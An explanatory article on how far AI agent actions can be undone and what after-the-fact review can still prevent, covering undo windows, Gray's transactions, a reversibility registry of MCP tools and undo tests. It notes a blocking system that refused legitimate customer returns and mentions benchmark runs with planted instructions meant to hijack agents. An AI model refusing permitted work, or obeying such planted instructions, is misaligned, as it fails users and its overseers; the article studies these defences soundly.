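# Reversibility and after-the-fact review of AI agent actions

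## What review after the fact can and cannot prevent

An AI agent is an AI system that can act through tools, for example by running code, calling an online service or sending a message. In after-the-fact review, a person or another system examines an action after the agent has taken it. Suppose a company leaves an agent running overnight. At 2 a.m. the agent edits the warehouse's packing schedule, which is stored in version control software that keeps every earlier version of the file. At 3 a.m. it emails a customer and promises a refund the company does not owe. At 9 a.m. an employee reads the log and sees that both actions were mistakes.

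The employee read both log entries with the same care but can undo only the schedule change, which takes one command. The email can't be recalled. The employee can send an apology, or the company can honour the promise, but the customer has already read the message and may have acted on it.

Companies have reasons to review an agent's work after the fact. People who must approve every step tend to stop reading what they approve, which *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) attributes to habituation and fatigue. A finished result is also often easier to judge than a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was above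 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, so they had not simply stopped watching.

Most agent actions appear to be reversible. Anthropic had a Claude model classify about a million tool calls (requests by an agent to a tool) from customers' agents, and the model judged 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The model had limited context for these judgments. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, so the rate for a customer-service agent is probably higher. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 500 tool calls in a night would take about four irreversible actions.

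### The argument in steps

The general claim behind the example goes like this:

1. Screening is review that can still stop a bad action from having its lasting effect. If the reviewer's verdict cannot change the effect, the review is not screening.
2. After-the-fact review starts when the agent has already acted, so the verdict can change the effect only if someone then undoes the action.
3. Some actions nobody can undo.
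4. For those actions, after-the-fact review is not screening, however carefully the reviewer reads. For other actions it is screening only while the undo remains available.

Step 1 is partly a definition, but it matches what people usually want from oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer needs "causal power" over the system or its effects. Without it, a person "could only watch the manifestation of a risk". They also rule out options that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. But they count reversing faulty decisions as a form of oversight, so the employee who restores the schedule at 9 a.m. is exercising oversight.

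Regulators make a similar distinction. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's summary of draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), human involvement in an automated decision is meaningful only if the reviewer sees the decision while it can still be changed, before the organisation applies it to a person. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making) treats a person's right to ask for human review after the decision as a separate safeguard. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, though a legal duty to allow reversal does not help much when the output is an email that has already been delivered.

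Step 2 is true of single actions, but it is easy to over-apply to repeated ones. Suppose an agent starts sending forty wrong emails an hour at 3 a.m. A reviewer who checks the log at 4 a.m. is too late to stop the first forty, but can stop the two hundred that would have gone out by 9 a.m. When harm comes from repetition, prompt review prevents much of it, though it doesn't help the customers who have already received an email.

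A company can often compensate for an action it cannot undo, usually with a refund, so a critic could also object that undoing is too strict a test. But compensation leaves the original effect in place and adds a second one. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tools into five reversibility classes in *Can You Undo It?* and point out that an action that can be compensated for can still do serious harm before the compensation arrives. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) likewise ranks compensation below prevention for irreversible payments, messages and disclosures. An action is therefore truly irreversible when nobody can undo it or adequately compensate for it. Where good compensation is available, late review still limits the damage, although it does not prevent the action.

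### What else review is for

The morning log still serves at least three purposes other than screening, even when the actions it records cannot be undone.

One use of review after the fact is assigning responsibility. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that reads customer records and sends an email, which the recipient reports the next day for disclosing something it should not have. Someone then has to establish what happened, whether it broke a policy and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues distinguish this inquiry from blocking an action as it runs, which is what prevents the harm. The inquiry also depends on having the right records. If the rule was "no email without approval" and the log has no field for approvals, reviewers cannot tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. *The 2026 Singapore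 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this kind of reconstruction as a separate principle, which it calls auditability.

A company may name the employee who reads the log as the person in charge of the agent's conduct, and then blame that employee for the email the agent sent six hours earlier. Sterz and colleagues hold that moral responsibility requires causal power, and the employee had none over that email. People seem to sense when they lack this power. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice perceived a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those who had one.

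Another purpose of review is learning. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which halts or overrides a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, which retrains or redesigns the system to prevent future harm. The employee who rewrites the agent's instructions so that it stops promising refunds is exercising systemic oversight. The change can prevent the mistake in later emails, but not in the one already sent. Its value depends on whether the mistake would have recurred and on how bad the first instance was. If the agent has deleted the only copy of something, learning from the mistake does not reduce that loss.

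Finally, review helps an organisation discover that it has harmed people, so that it can compensate them. Those people may struggle to report the harm themselves. Shi and DiFranzo observe that a customer or colleague may know that a record changed but not that an agent changed it, and may have no way to find the entry in the log.

Judging by what they publish, builders of agents have so far put more effort into recording agents' actions than into repairing their effects. Shi and DiFranzo checked 63 public papers and documents about agents for clear descriptions of safeguards. They found monitoring or traces in 37, a checkpoint (where the agent must wait for a decision) before a consequential action in 6, and recovery in 2. One person did most of the coding, the sample was not random, and a system may have an undo function that its documentation leaves out. But the survey *Always-On Agents*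 (2026) found something similar in a larger set, where 27 of 435 works had any mechanism for rollback, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state. People can easily mistake a detailed log for control over the actions it records.

### Gray's three kinds of action

Database engineers met this problem long before AI agents existed. The standard treatment comes from Jim Gray, a computer scientist then at Tandem Computers, and is based on the transaction, a group of actions that a system treats as a single unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do. A bank transfer, for example, must both take money from one account and add it to another. A transaction either commits, which makes its effects final, or aborts, in which case the system undoes whatever it had done so far. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the idea to contract law, where the parties may negotiate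 for as long as they like and nothing binds them until they sign.

Not every action fits this scheme, so Gray divided actions into three kinds:

- **Unprotected** actions need no undoing if the transaction aborts. Gray's examples are operations on temporary files and the sending of intermediate messages.
- **Protected** actions are those that the system can undo, and must undo if the transaction aborts. Ordinary database operations belong here.
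- **Real** actions are beyond undoing once done. Gray's examples are operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

The system keeps an undo log for protected actions, which records each action and the value it replaced. To abort, the system works through the log and restores the old values. Gray compared the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth and followed back to the entrance after killing the Minotaur. The string let Theseus retrace his steps but did not revive the Minotaur, which, as Gray put it, "was not a protected object".

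Gray's rule is that real actions must wait until the transaction commits. The system records the planned action, finishes everything else, and carries out the action only as part of the commit, so all the checking happens before the irreversible step. A cash machine built this way can check the balance, debit the account, discover a problem, and abort before any banknotes have come out.

Once a transaction commits, it can only be corrected by another transaction. If an employer underpays someone, it makes a second payment for the difference, which Jim Gray called a compensating transaction. Gray later gave another example in Dr. Dobb's' *A Conversation with Jim Gray*. Someone who hands over a dollar bill can ask for it back, but that is a new action, and the other person may refuse. Compensation may also repair very little. For a fired missile, Bruce Lindsay suggests in *Jim Gray at IBM*,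 the compensation is to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies".

In these terms, the overnight agent's edit to the schedule was a protected action. Its email was also protected while it sat in an outbox, because the company could have deleted it without trace, but it became a real action once it was delivered. Gray listed ordinary message operations among the protected actions, which makes sense inside a system that can hide a message until the commit.

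Gray also saw where the scheme fails, and his example is close to what people now ask AI agents to do. A travel agent books a flight, a car and a hotel for one customer. The customer thinks of the trip as one transaction, but each company treats its booking as a complete transaction, final as soon as it is made. If the customer cancels, the travel agent cannot abort the bookings and has to run a compensating transaction with each company. Gray suggested that if this fails too, the system might just send the message "Help, I can't handle this" to a human.

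Researchers have since applied Gray's rule to AI agents. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's external effects until they pass a check against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. Once an effect has reached the outside world, Cordon leaves it to audit or compensation. *Atomix* (2026) also delays irreversible effects until commit, but lets some reversible ones run immediately for speed. Outsiders can see those effects before the system decides whether to keep them, so being able to undo an action does not guarantee that nobody noticed it.

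### The timing condition

Gray's division treats reversibility as a property of the action. For a reviewer it is also a matter of time, because most undo facilities expire. A service may keep deleted files for 30 days, or let a customer cancel an order for an hour. Call the time during which someone can still reverse an action the undo window, *W*, and call the time between the action and the discovery that it was a mistake *D*. Leaving aside the time that the undo itself takes, review can reverse the mistake only if

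*D* < *W*.

An action that nobody can ever undo has *W* = 0, so review after the fact always comes too late. Nian and colleagues propose measuring Audit Detection Latency, the time from a violation to the finding that it was one, which is very close to *D*. They treat it as a diagnostic of audit quality, and a system with a long delay can still pass their test of auditability. That seems right for assigning responsibility, but whether review works as screening depends on the delay.

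Take a company that reviews its agent's work once a week and can undo any action for 48 hours. Suppose mistakes fall evenly over the week and the reviewer spots every one of them immediately. When the review begins, the mistakes that still meet the condition are those from the last two days out of seven:

48 hours / 168 hours = 2/7 ≈ 29%.

The other 71% are just as visible in the log, but the company can no longer reverse them. If the company reviews the log every *T* hours and can reverse an action for *W* hours, where *W* is less than *T*, the reversible share is *W*/*T*. A daily review with the same 48-hour window would catch every action in time to reverse it.

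The assumptions are generous. If the reviewer takes six hours to work through the log before ordering any reversals, the share falls to 42/168, or 25%. Timing within the week can matter even more. Suppose the agent works only from Monday to Friday and the review is on Monday at 9 a.m. The window then reaches back only to Saturday morning, when the agent was idle, so the reversible share is zero. Moving the same review to Friday evening puts Thursday's and Friday's mistakes, 40% of the total, inside the window without adding any reviews.

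Full reversal can also become impossible before the advertised undo window closes. A service may keep an old version of a web page for 30 days, but if a customer reads the wrong price ten minutes after the change and places an order, restoring the old version won't undo the order. Full reversal is possible only until the saved copy expires or someone outside sees the change or acts on it, whichever comes first.

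Meeting the condition does not prevent the harm a mistake does before it is reversed. The employee restored the packing schedule exactly, well within its window, but the night shift had been packing orders from the wrong version since 2 a.m. Those seven hours of work are lost, and the staff must now unpack the orders. If a mistake does *h* units of harm per hour while it stands, reversing it after a delay of *D* hours leaves a loss of *h* × *D*. Shi and DiFranzo make the same point about software: a developer can revert a bad change to shared code, but by then colleagues have spent time reviewing it, automated processes have run on it, and people may have copied a public release.

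## Which agent actions can be undone: a registry of 536 tools

A company can plan its reviews around the undo window only if it knows, before the agent acts, which actions it can undo. Waghmare and Sufi tried to record this for 536 tools that agents can call. They tested some of their entries by performing an action and then trying to undo it. Several undos failed, and some destroyed other people's work.

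The 536 tools come from 20 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers. MCP is an open standard that lets AI applications find and call outside tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools.

### The five classes

Waghmare and Sufi give each tool a class from R0 to R4 and suggest how freely an agent should use the tools in each class. The examples below come from servers for Git, a version control program, and SQLite, a database program. In Git, a commit is a saved version of a project.

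| Class | Recovery | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing, so there is nothing to recover | `git_diff_staged` displays the changes selected for the next commit | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The exact prior state can come back | `git_commit` saves a new version | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | `create_table` adds a table to a database | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
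| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | `git_reset` deselects the changes chosen for the next commit | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | `write_query` changes data in a database | Never act alone |

The rule for R1 tools is to act and then notify, which amounts to after-the-fact review. For every other class of tool that changes something, a person must approve either the action or a budget for it beforehand. R3 also includes changes to access rights, passwords and service availability, regardless of how easy they are to reverse technically.

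`write_query` is in R4, even though Gray developed undo logs for databases, because the tool commits each change before it returns a result to the agent. That leaves no open transaction to abort, so the old values are lost unless someone saved them beforehand.

Many tools can do both harmless and destructive things, depending on the request. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify a tool by its broadest effect and write rules that lower the class for narrowly defined requests. These rules have to be strict because a database request that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can still call a function that changes data. Their software passed all 738 checks of the rules, but they derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them. An unclassified tool counts as R4 unless trustworthy hints from its maker support a lower class.

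A company can also lower a tool's class by saving the prior state before each call. The software must confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead, and if the copying fails, the original class applies. A saved copy of a file covers only that file, so it can't justify a lower class for a payment or disclosure made in the same step.

Fixed classes give little information about the time or other resources needed to undo an action. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) accounts for this by defining an action as reversible within budget *k* if later actions can undo its outcomes at a cost of at most *k*. If restoring a database takes two hours, a company that can be offline for a day may treat the change as reversible, but one that can be offline for only ten minutes should not. When undoing an action would exceed any acceptable budget, the agent can ask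 a human before acting.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) sorts the actions of agents that operate ordinary screens and buttons into just three classes: reversible, compensatable and irreversible. Its undo dialog previews which steps the software would restore and marks the ones it cannot. This preview seems worth copying, since a reviewer who sees a single "undo" button may assume it covers everything.

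### What exact restoration requires

To put an action in R1, Waghmare and Sufi require three things:

1. Someone has recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the call.
2. The party responsible for the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
3. No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Suppose an agent shortens a document in another department's folder. If the log records only "document edited", the deleted text can't be restored from it. If the log does contain the text, the agent's owner may still need the other department's permission to put it back. And if a supplier has already downloaded the short version, restoring the long one does not change what the supplier read. An audit log may therefore meet the recording requirement but not the other two, permission to restore the text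 and the ability to reverse the edit's effects.

Even the recording requirement is harder to meet than it looks. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that modify their own settings and tools. In one example, an agent changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 60. The new setting doesn't show the old value, so someone has to save the old value before the change. They also have to record whether the setting existed at all, because if it didn't, the correct undo is to delete it rather than restore a number.

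Sah and colleagues had a language model write such modifications for 600 tasks. By their count, 478 did what the task required, but 197 of those (41%) failed a test in which software tried to undo them from a range of starting states. Much of the problem was the limited set of commands for saving and restoring. A recovery program that had information the model lacked could repair 48 of the 197 with a basic set of commands and 191 with a richer set. Most of the changes were therefore recoverable in principle, but only if the system had saved the right details in advance.

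The outsider requirement is the most open to interpretation. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. But if a change triggers a notification as a side effect, they classify it by whether someone can undo the change itself. A stricter reader could count every notification as a disclosure and move many tools to a higher class.

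### How far the labels can be trusted

The table below gives the number of tools in each class and the results of a review in which Sufi, one of the two authors, rated a sample of the tools again.

| Class | Tools | Share | Rated again | Same class | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 62.1% | 34 | 28 | 6 | 0 |
| R1 | 31 | 5.8% | 31 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| R2 | 18 | 3.4% | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0 |
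| R3 | 39 | 7.3% | 33 | 11 | 20 | 2 |
| R4 | 115 | 21.5% | 34 | 30 | 0 | 4 |

Most of the 536 tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are irreversible and 31 (15%) are restorable, so under the scheme an agent can act first and notify someone later with very few of the 203.

The second ratings leave even fewer restorable tools. Of the 148 second ratings, 75 matched the first ratings, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The reviewer kept only one of the 31 restorable tools in R1 and moved 15 to R2, 10 to R3 and 5 to R4. The two sets of ratings agreed much more often at both ends of the scale.

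This check was not independent, because AI helped to draft the original labels and an AI system also proposed the class for 139 of the 148 ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. At least one proposal wrongly classed a browser search tool as harmless, although the tool has an option to write results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat the 51% match as a measure of accuracy. They attribute the differences partly to assumptions about who might observe a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures.

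The 51% also understates agreement between the two sets of labels across the whole registry, because the sample included nearly every tool from the small, disputed classes. Weighting each class by its size raises agreement to about 74%. With the same weighting, the irreversible share is about 31% under the second ratings, compared with 21.5% under the first, though the 31% depends heavily on three tools that the reviewer moved from R0 to R4.

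Tool makers' descriptions are another possible source of labels. MCP lets a maker attach hints to a tool, such as whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data and whether it reaches outside systems. The MCP specification warns against trusting these hints unless they come from a trusted source. Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could find comparable evidence. The translated class differed from the registry's for 118 tools. It was higher for 85 and lower for 33. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the registry had hints that translated to R0.

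Some of the mismatch was inevitable, because no combination of hints corresponds to R2. If a company required approval for tools rated R2 or higher, switching from the registry to the hints would add the requirement for 41 tools and remove it for 20.

Many makers attach no hints to their tools. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from one large part of the official MCP registry and was able to start 195 of them. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no hints. Makers usually add hints to all of their tools or to none, as 72 servers had hints on every tool and 122 had no hints on any. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no hints, which suggests that a registry of 20 chosen servers also overstates how common hints are among the tools an agent might meet elsewhere.

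### Restoring a file can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when someone else has worked on a file between the agent's mistake and the undo. Their software saved a copy of a text file, let an agent's edit go through, made a further edit on behalf of a colleague, and then tried to remove the agent's edit. They compared three methods:

- **Whole-file restoration** writes the saved copy back, whatever the file now contains.
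- **The unchanged-only guard** writes the saved copy back if the file is exactly as the agent left it. Otherwise it leaves the file alone and defers to a person.
- **The three-way merge** compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's, but defers to a person if the two edits overlap.

They ran each method on four versions of the file, and all four gave the same results:

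| After the agent's edit | Whole-file restoration | Unchanged-only guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Defers | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Colleague edits the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Defers | Defers |

In a further scenario the software could not save a copy beforehand, and it withheld the agent's edit.

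Whole-file restoration brought back the original file every time, so a team that tests its undo function by comparing the result with the original would record a perfect score while losing the colleague's work. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a proper test must separately check that later legitimate changes survive.

The guard will rarely repair anything in a busy shared file, though it never destroys anything. The merge repairs more, at least for text, but it can still go wrong in ways that these tests would not detect. For example, if the colleague's new paragraph discusses a figure that the agent inserted, a merge can remove the figure and leave the discussion. The edits in the tests also happened one after another, so the results don't cover a colleague who is typing while the undo runs.

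The timing of review therefore matters even where old versions are kept forever. A colleague may start building on the agent's edit within minutes, and it may then be impossible to restore the old version without losing the colleague's work. The longer a company waits to review, the more staff work an undo puts at risk.

### Undoing changes in Git and databases

The same problem occurred in Git and SQLite. Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools through 16 scenarios, each with two sets of test data, and tried the obvious undo in each case.

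The documented undo for `git_commit` moves the project back one version and leaves the files on disk unchanged. This worked after an ordinary commit. But if a colleague had made another commit in the meantime, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the project's history and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. With a guard that first checked whether the latest commit was the agent's, the undo did not run in this case, and both commits were kept.

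The undo also failed in a case that involved no colleague. When the agent had committed in the middle of a merge between two lines of work, the undo restored the files but not Git's markers that a merge is in progress. `git_commit` is one of the 31 tools in R1, so this result contradicts the registry's label, at least for this undo and in this situation.

`git_reset` clears the selection of changes for the next commit. Selecting the same file again usually reverses this. But if the user kept editing the file after first selecting it, selecting it again picks up the newer draft. The user's files are unaffected, but their choice of what to commit is lost.

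In SQLite, the natural way to undo `create_table` is to delete the table. Doing so restored the database to its earlier state, except that an empty internal table remained if the deleted table had numbered its rows automatically. That harmless leftover is why the tool is in R2 rather than R1. If someone had added a row to the table before it was deleted, that row was lost too, and the database again looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

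The best results came from an undo that restored only the value the agent had changed. After `write_query` changed a value, the testers' software restored the old value from a saved copy, but only if the current value was still the one the agent had written. This preserved later changes to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the software left the newer value in place.

### Closing a browser tab

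When a browser agent closes a tab, it may do no harm or may destroy an hour of someone's writing. Waghmare and Sufi typed a short draft into a web form, edited it, and closed the tab. They then compared two ways of recovering the final text, opening the page afresh and using the browser's command for reopening a closed tab.

When the page had saved nothing, opening it afresh recovered no text in Chromium, Firefox or Safari. Reopening the closed tab recovered the full draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and it recovered nothing from a rich text editor (one that supports formatting) in any of the three. When the page had saved every keystroke on the user's computer, both methods recovered the full draft in all three browsers. When it had saved only the first edit, opening the page afresh recovered only that edit.

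The browsers ran under different conditions, so the tests don't show that Safari itself is worse. But they do show that you can tell little from a tool's name about whether its effects are reversible. The registry puts closing a tab in R3, which is a fair average, though some of these drafts were more recoverable than that and others less. The Git, database and browser tests all used artificial examples chosen to test particular claims, so they cannot show how often undo fails in practice.

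### An algebraic version

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, define reversibility mathematically. They are interested in users who change their minds while an agent is working, but the question of what the agent can take back is the same. Write exec(*a*) for the effect of an action *a* on the world. They distinguish four classes:

- **Idempotent (I)** actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged.
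- **Reversible (R)** actions have an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) = id, which means that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ changes nothing overall. Creating a file and deleting it is their example.
- **Compensable (K)** actions have no exact inverse, but a further action makes the result acceptable. Cancelling a ticket for a fee is one.
- **Irreversible (X)** actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of the only copy of some data.

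The formal condition for the first class is that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. This condition is too weak because setting a switch to "on" meets it but still changes the world, so the verbal definition is better.

The definition of a reversible action has a more serious gap, because it assumes that the inverse comes straight after the action. In practice a colleague may do something else, *b*, in between. What the reviewer wants is for the undo to leave *b* standing:

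exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*b*) ∘ exec(*a*) = exec(*b*).

This follows if *a* and *b* commute, meaning that their order makes no difference, because *a*⁻¹ can then cancel *a*. Edits to separate paragraphs usually commute, but creating a table and adding a row to it do not, since the row can't exist without the table. Unlike applying an inverse, restoring the whole file wipes out *b* even when *a* and *b* commute, because it returns the file to a fixed earlier state.

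Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, while the rules of Waghmare and Sufi's registry class it as irreversible. A correction is enough for a wrong meeting time but not for a leaked salary list, so a single class for all emails will be wrong for one of them.

The paper uses these classes to score a whole task by its reversibility ratio ρ, the share of the tools available for the task that are idempotent or reversible (R0 or R1). An agent with twelve such tools out of sixteen has ρ = 0.75. If all 536 registry tools were available for one task, ρ would be 0.68.

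They also prove what they call the Irreversibility Cost Principle, which applies when a user's new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done. If that action was compensable, the agent has to take further action to compensate for it. If it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instruction. The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definitions. The principle is mostly useful as a reminder that this problem calls for tools with better undo functions rather than a more capable model.

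A corollary states that at least (1 − ρ)*n* of *n* actions are expected to have unavoidable costs. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, which agents don't do. An agent that reads files all day and sends one email will take far fewer such actions than the formula predicts.

To test the theory, Zhai and colleagues simulated an agent planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report. As soon as the agent took an action it could not exactly reverse, the simulated user made a conflicting request, such as asking for an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent a proposal for an indoor dinner. One method, the Revision Absorber, went back only as far as the earliest conflicting action, while another undid everything and started again. An AI judge gave them similar scores on a five-point scale, 3.07 for the Absorber and 3.17 for the full restart, but the Absorber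 discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps, compared with 11.41 for the restart.

The Absorber's marks fell from 3.70 when every tool was reversible to 2.92 at ρ = 0.25. An agent that knew the user's final wishes from the start, and so had nothing to undo, also dropped, from 3.89 to 3.36. About two thirds of the Absorber's drop may therefore reflect tasks that were harder for other reasons, which weakens the evidence for the ratio as a predictor.

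### Using reversibility to decide when to ask

A registry could reduce the number of approval requests by identifying changes that an agent can safely make without asking. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on records of 2,158 earlier runs by agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found no reduction.

The runs came from two benchmarks, AgentDojo, in which some runs contain planted instructions meant to hijack the agent, and tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service. For each recorded call, Waghmare and Sufi worked out whether a given policy would have stopped to ask. Their policy, the session guard, asks before any call rated R2 or higher. Once the agent has read data, the guard also treats any call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared the guard with a simple rule based on whether a call reads or writes.

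Across the 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. The numbers were identical in five of the seven subject areas. The guard made four fewer requests than the simple rule in office tasks and 13 more in workplace chat. The lack of savings makes sense because few changes are exactly restorable, so a policy that exempts only R0 and R1 will ask about nearly everything that a read/write rule asks about. Saving copies of files in advance removed only one request from these runs.

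The guard did better on attacks. The researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 successful attacks, and the guard would have stopped to ask in all 29, compared with 18 for the simple rule. The whole difference came from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated these visits as ordinary reading, the guard also caught 18. A more lenient rule that asked only about high-severity actions made 1,087 requests and caught nine. Because these were recordings, the figures don't show what the agents would have done after a refusal, or whether a person would have refused.

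Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, avoid fixed labels for calls. Before an agent changes anything, their software searches for a sequence of further tool calls that would undo the change, using a list of relations between tools that a person has written for that subject area. Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1:

- An exact inverse scores *w*, the list author's confidence in the entry.
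- A reversal that works only under some condition scores *w* if the condition holds now, and 0 if it does not.
- A compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- A tool that uses up something irreplaceable, or that reaches outside the system, scores 0.

An undo sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the software blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. For example, a two-step undo might combine an exact inverse that scores 0.99 with a compensation that has *w* = 0.9 and a loss of 0.2. The compensation scores 0.72, so the sequence does too, and the software blocks the call.

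POLAR improved results on tau-squared-bench in only eight of 18 combinations of model and subject area. It helped most with weaker models on airline tasks, where the average score of the small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.35 to 0.46. On retail tasks, the score of the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. There, POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges, which customers often legitimately want. An irreversible action can be exactly what the user asked for, and a system that simply refuses it will fail the user. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme allows for such requests because a person can authorise an R4 action.

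It is also unclear whether the search itself contributed anything. The score for airline tasks improved by 0.080 with the full set of undo relations, and by 0.087 when Kang and colleagues removed almost all of them, so that the software blocked nearly every change. Blocking weak agents more often may explain the whole gain. The software also never runs the undo sequence it finds, and at the time of the call it cannot account for what coworkers will later build on the change.

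### How often agents take irreversible actions

The registry's 21.5% is a share of tools, regardless of how often agents call each one. Anthropic's 0.8% is a share of 998,481 randomly sampled calls. The Claude model that classified these calls had access to the agent's instructions and the conversation so far. Besides reversibility, it assessed risk, autonomy and safeguards. It identified at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, for 80% of calls and some human involvement in 73%. The 73% is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

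The two percentages differ mainly because agents spend most of their time reading and editing, but the percentages are also based on different definitions. Waghmare and Sufi label each tool by the worst it can do, while Claude judged what each call appeared to do.

The 0.8% is based on data from only one provider, covering late 2025 to early 2026. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the calls by hand, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude could not distinguish real actions from tests, so some financial trades in the data may never have taken place. Sampling by call gives more weight to jobs with many steps, such as repeated file edits, which probably lowers the irreversible share.

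Tools that directly change outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026). Many such changes are reversible, but a rate of irreversibility measured at the start of 2026 may already be too low.

If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one among 100 calls would be

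1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55, or 55%.

Calls are not independent, however, because they belong to tasks and agents have different jobs. Suppose that 90% of agents only edit code and make no irreversible calls, while the other 10% deal with customers and 8% of their calls are irreversible. The overall rate is still 0.8%, but the chance of at least one irreversible call in 100 is only about 10% for a randomly chosen agent, compared with almost 100% for a customer-facing one.

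Dependence between calls can also raise the figure. If every task takes 125 calls and ends with one email to a customer, the rate is again 0.8%, but a random stretch of 100 consecutive calls includes an email 80% of the time. Anthropic's researchers could not tell which pattern is more common, because they had no reliable way to link calls into sessions. A company that keeps its own logs can measure the share of its agent's sessions that included an irreversible action, without assuming that calls are independent.

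## GoEX and undo logs: acting first and reviewing the result

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GOEX* that users should normally supervise an agent by reviewing its actions afterwards, which they called "post-facto validation". They built GoEX, a runtime (software that carries out the actions an agent chooses), to support this. The agent acts, and the user looks at the result and can undo it. Waghmare and Sufi, who wrote later, would rarely let an agent change something first and notify someone afterwards.

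### Judging results instead of plans

The main argument for GoEX is that people find a result easier to judge than the code that will produce it. Suppose an agent writes forty lines of code to rename a user's 300 holiday photos by date. To approve the code before it runs, the user has to work out how it treats photos with no date, or two photos taken in the same second. Most people can't do this, and programmers find it slow. Once the code has run, anyone can scroll through the folder and see whether the names look right.

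Reviewing the result can also reveal mistakes that are not in the plan. If some of the photos came from a camera whose clock was a year slow, correct code will still give those photos the wrong names. The user may notice this when looking in the folder, but would not notice it by reading the code.

Patil and colleagues prefer to check results, but not in every case. They suggest that tasting a cake is probably better than reading its recipe, but that with an audit report it may be better to check the process. That seems right, because an audit report with invented figures can read as well as an honest one. They call their preference "somewhat philosophical" and expect it to suit most of the settings they have in mind, which are complex systems of small software services.

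Users may also see only part of the result. The photos could be named correctly even though the code emptied another folder to make room for temporary files. Patil and colleagues recognise that users often can't see an agent's intermediate steps. A reviewer therefore needs a list of everything the agent changed, as well as the output the user asked for.

### How GoEX undoes an action

GoEX treats files, databases and outside services differently, because its ability to undo an action depends on how much access it has. For files and databases, it can either keep the earlier version or use a language model to write a command that reverses the action.

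GoEX uses Git to keep earlier versions of files and restricts the agent to one folder, since Git can't track changes outside it. If the user chooses to have the model write the undo instead, the model also writes a test. GoEX copies the folder into an isolated container, runs the action and then the undo, and compares the copy with the original. For some operations it compares only the file names, so it would miss a file with the right name but the wrong contents.

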